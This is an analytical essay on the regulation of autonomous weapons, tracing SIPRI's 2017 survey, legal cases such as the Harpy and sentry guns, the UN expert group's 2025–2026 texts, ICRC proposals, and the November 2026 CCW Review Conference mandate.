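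The missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but they do not prove that the drones selected targets, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would look the same. The claim that they selected targets rests on the code, which the public knows about only from Ukrainian officials and experts. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the one that killed the three civilians. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), that drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, so the attack also does not show how well the software recognises targets.

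The 2017 finding is out of date. Drones with machine vision now track targets routinely, and Ukraine says that Russia has been testing drones that choose their own targets in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine is running similar tests in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, with no reported deaths. Using machine learning to choose targets is still experimental, but the experiments now take place in combat. Boulanin and Verbruggen had expected the problem of verification to delay deployment, but Russia still launched an experimental system at a city.

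### Offensive weapons that select targets

Another of the survey's main findings was that loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets autonomously, but this did not fit its own evidence. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe Dual-Mode Brimstone, an offensive missile that searches an area for its own target, as operational. They probably overlooked it in the summary because they had left guided munitions out of their dataset.

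The finding is even harder to defend in 2026. If the Ukrainian account is right, the Molniya flies to a chosen place and selects a target as it approaches. Nothing in that account suggests that it circles looking for one, so it works more like Brimstone than like the Harpy.

Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons, cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and these reports are weaker evidence than wreckage that outsiders can inspect. The study also describes Russian drones and missiles with the more modest ability to keep homing in on a target after losing contact with the operator. Cruise missiles have compared camera images with stored ones since the 1980s, when the American Tomahawk did so to navigate, so image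 matching alone does not mean that a missile chooses its target.

Western developers are working on target selection too. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone with NATO backing picked its own target and bombed it, but that it relied on a map a person had drawn.

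## Whether rules should follow function and context of use

Boulanin and Verbruggen ended their 2017 survey with eight recommendations for the new UN expert group, three of which are central to their argument. They wanted the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), because the human's role varies from one function to the next. They also wanted delegates to shift their focus from "full" autonomy to how autonomy changes the nature, place and timing of human decisions in war. Finally, they wanted legal and ethical arguments to start from actual weapons.

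Boulanin and Verbruggen objected to the focus on "full" autonomy partly for practical reasons. The Pentagon, the only body they found with a clear military policy on autonomy, said it wanted machines to complement human decisions, not replace them. The researchers also argued that people will always control a weapon at some level, since people write its programs. That is true, but it applies both to a programmer who finished work a year before the attack and to an operator who approves each shot. States disagree about how much control is enough, and Boulanin and Verbruggen put that question to the delegates without answering it.

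The other five recommendations were about widening the talks. Boulanin and Verbruggen advised delegates to look at swarms and intelligence processing as well as targeting, learn what machine learning can and cannot do, and ask aircraft and car makers how they test automated systems. They said any monitoring should concentrate on the late stages of development, where military and civilian products diverge, so that it does not hamper civilian research. They also warned that terrorists could arm civilian technology.

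SIPRI's researchers expected most states and civil society experts to find most existing systems unproblematic, and asked delegates to explain why, and when and where that would stop being true. Their survey suggests that these systems are tolerated because most of the weapons that fire by themselves are supervised defences against fast incoming missiles or rockets. Whether they are acceptable depends largely on how armed forces use them. If a crew left a ship's gun switched on and unsupervised beside a civilian air route, most of the reasons for tolerating it would no longer apply, even though the gun itself had not changed.

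### A radar-seeking munition in two places

Boulanin and Verbruggen suggested loitering munitions as a case study because they are offensive weapons already in use. They named three variables: the nature and complexity of the area, how long the munition loiters, and the human command over it during that time. They left the case study to the delegates, but their discussion of international humanitarian law (IHL) contains most of the reasoning needed for it.

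A crew might send a radar-seeking Harpy on a short flight over an isolated air defence site. The Harpy cannot tell whether civilians are near the radar, but Boulanin and Verbruggen think such a weapon could be lawful in remote areas generally free of civilians. A commander can weigh the likely civilian harm against the military advantage before launch, and that judgement will probably still hold a few minutes later. Nobody commands the Harpy while it loiters, but a supervisor would have little to notice.

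If the crew sends the same Harpy to loiter for hours near a city, a radar there may stand next to a road or a block of flats. IHL forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the Harpy can assess neither. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two military lawyers whom Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, think people could program acceptable levels of civilian harm in advance if they set them conservatively. This would not help the Harpy, which cannot detect bystanders. The commander would have to make the assessment before launch, and it would have to remain valid for the entire flight, even though people move about and the military value of destroying a particular radar can change during those hours.

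Human command matters much more on the second flight. The Harop, a related munition, can fly with an operator who watches the attack and can abort it. IHL also requires attackers to take feasible precautions in their choice of weapon. Thurnher infers that using an autonomous weapon could be unlawful if a remotely controlled one would protect civilians better without any military disadvantage. A force that owned both munitions would therefore struggle to justify sending the Harpy to the city, unless it had good reason to expect the Harop's radio link to fail.

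The example supports regulating the context of use, since a rule about the machine alone would treat the two flights alike. It also exposes a weakness, because Boulanin and Verbruggen set no thresholds for the three variables. They do not say how many minutes are too many or how close to a city is too close, so a commander who wanted to launch could easily argue that it was acceptable.

### A sentry gun without a supervisor

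Context helps less when the target is a person. Boulanin and Verbruggen report two views on using a sentry gun such as the Super aEgis II without human supervision. Some experts consider this unlawful in every case, because the gun cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers or judge proportionality. Others consider it lawful where one can reasonably assume that no civilians will appear and where the circumstances make the use of force proportionate. Their example is the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea. The example is hypothetical, because the 1953 armistice prohibits such weapons in the zone and South Korea never put the gun there.

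The second view deals with civilians but neglects wounded and surrendering fighters, whom IHL also protects and who can turn up in places where civilians never go. Nathalie Weizmann, a legal scholar whom Boulanin and Verbruggen quote, wrote in 2014 that a machine would have to recognise such people, detect doubtful cases and then hold its fire. Detecting raised arms, as the SGR-A1 reportedly could, would not protect a wounded soldier who cannot raise them. The maker of the Super aEgis II was reportedly working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform, but this would not protect surrendering soldiers, who still wear the enemy's uniform.

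### SIPRI's later work on human control

In June 2020 SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took up the question of what control means in practice. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and colleagues sorted the available measures into three categories:

- limits on the weapon's parameters of use, such as its types of target and the duration and area of its operation
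- control of the environment, for example by keeping civilians out of the area
- human–machine interaction, such as supervising the weapon and stepping in when necessary

The Harpy's users have few options within these categories. A force attacking enemy territory can rarely clear civilians from the area, and nobody supervises the munition after launch, so almost all the control has to come from limits on target, time and place.

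SIPRI then studied the law on autonomous weapons. Its June 2021 study examined the limits IHL places on these weapons and the type and degree of human–machine interaction IHL requires. An October 2022 report covered responsibility for violations, and a March 2023 report covered what IHL permits, prohibits and requires when states develop and use these weapons.

In June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun compared autonomous weapons with AI decision-support systems, which help people choose targets but leave the attack to them. The comparison tests the limits of the functional approach, because a rule about attacks made without an operator's approval does not cover software that only recommends attacks. People can still make fatal errors with a machine's help, as the officers of the USS Vincennes did, so a rule limited to autonomous attacks would address only part of the problem.

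SIPRI's next study, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard and Goussac, came out in September 2025. States still disagreed widely. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, wrote that two of the main disagreements were over what counts as LAWS and how to ensure human control over them.

### The UN experts' working description

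By then, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had written much of a common text. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. This functional description sets no minimum level of intelligence, and a weapon need not learn or understand anyone's intent to meet it.

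Two clarifications make the description broad. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if its users use it only against objects. Read literally, the description includes the Phalanx ship's gun, active protection systems, the Harpy and the Brimstone missile. It depends on what a weapon "can" do, so it also seems to include the Super aEgis II, whichever mode its customers have chosen. It does not include a drone that only follows a target chosen by its operator. Existing weapons are not generally exempt, but the experts left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" at a later stage.

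Meeting the description does not make a weapon illegal. Under the December text, states may not use LAWS that are incapable of complying with IHL, or LAWS whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. All other LAWS need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should provide it through measures such as limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and ensuring that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. A LAWS should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through learning during use.

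These measures closely resemble SIPRI's recommendations. Area and time appear directly, and the provisions on deactivation and mission changes cover part of what Boulanin and Verbruggen meant by command during loitering. The experts drew on many states' proposals, so the resemblance does not prove that SIPRI influenced them. They set no numerical limits, and they wrote "should" for the practical measures, which is weaker than an obligation.

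The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the report includes a characterization of LAWS, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced deletions and some fundamental changes at the last minute. The December text is therefore good evidence of the experts' approach but unreliable on the details of the final report. According to the headline of Morales's *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (2026), the UN had defined autonomous weapons but diluted control over them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating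 a treaty.

### Existing defences, outright bans and verification

States that depend on automatic air defence have reason to worry about a functional description, because it puts their ships' guns in the same class as a drone that seeks out and attacks people. Turkey tried to limit the consequences by stating, according to a UN transcript, that the final report sets no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The December text would not have required such control either. Under that text, control only has to suit the context, so a supervised gun that fires at incoming missiles could probably comply.

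States could instead exclude air defence systems altogether. That would bring back labelling whole weapons, and it would exempt these systems even when their operators used them carelessly near civilian air traffic. Exempting a particular use, such as supervised defence against incoming missiles, would avoid this.

A narrow definition, such as Britain's 2017 test of whether a machine understands higher-level intent, would also protect existing defences, but it would leave out the Harpy near the city too. Boulanin and Verbruggen would reply that the legal problem there comes from the task and the surroundings, however simple the software. Britain has since "warmly" welcomed the experts' report, so it can apparently accept a different description for the UN talks.

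Russia objects to any new rules. It told the September meeting that IHL already applies in full, that LAWS could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. This takes reliance on context to an extreme, because every state would judge its own conduct. The result would probably be uneven, judging by Boulanin and Verbruggen's figures. States have to review the legality of new weapons before using them, yet in 2017 fewer than 20 of the 174 parties to the relevant treaty were known to have a procedure for doing so. Austria also warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

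The ICRC thinks rules about context do not go far enough. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) supports the draft report's description of LAWS and requirements for human control, but asks for two additions. One is a ban on LAWS that target people, worded much like the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The other would limit the targets of LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and radars.

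The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violating IHL, which protects the wounded and surrendering as well as civilians. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. For objects, it argues that some may stop being military objectives before the weapon strikes. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may have since returned to civilian use.

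The table applies the two proposals to weapons discussed above, assuming that each attacks without an operator's approval. The results are inferences from the ICRC's wording.

| Weapon | Target | Result under the two proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Incoming missiles | Not ruled out |
| Harpy | Air-defence radars | Not ruled out, even near a city |
| Super aEgis II | People | Banned |
| Russia's Molniya drone, if Ukraine's account is right | A propane tank at a petrol station | Ruled out, because the tank is not military by nature |

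Both proposals fit the functional approach, since they depend on what a weapon selects and attacks. They would settle the dispute over the sentry gun by banning its unsupervised use everywhere, including in places where some lawyers think it could be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is justified because a gun sold for an empty border can end up somewhere else. Neither proposal would ban the use of the Harpy near the city, however, so states would still need limits on time and area. The ICRC wants both a ban on some targets and rules about context, since they address different dangers.

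Verification is a harder problem. An outsider watching a Super aEgis II fire could not easily tell which mode its operators had chosen. The December text would leave verification to the states themselves, through their own legal reviews, voluntary exchanges of practice and internal investigations. It does not provide for outside inspection.

This objection applies at least as strongly to the alternatives. A weapon's ability to select people as targets lies in its software, as would any ability to understand a commander's intent, so checking compliance with a ban or a narrow definition would also require access to the code. Some facts about context are easier to establish. After the attack in Zaporizhzhia, outsiders could learn where the drone exploded and whom it killed without seeing its code. The draft that the ICRC endorsed in August included a traceability requirement, which could give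 investigators better records if the state concerned agreed to share them.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

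The CCW decides by consensus, however, so a single country can block a proposal. The fullest account of the final night is by Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. He reports that supporters gave up the word "protocol", which would have implied a binding agreement, to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

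States then agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they did not commit to binding rules. They left the instrument's legal force undecided. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen as falling short. The Swiss foreign ministry described it as a mandate to begin drafting, according to a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

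The mandate also leaves open whether the instrument will ban any weapon outright. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, still expects the talks to separate weapons that IHL forbids from those that states may use under regulation (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Russia and the United States can each block any list of forbidden weapons. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would not need either country's consent, but it would bind them only if they joined.
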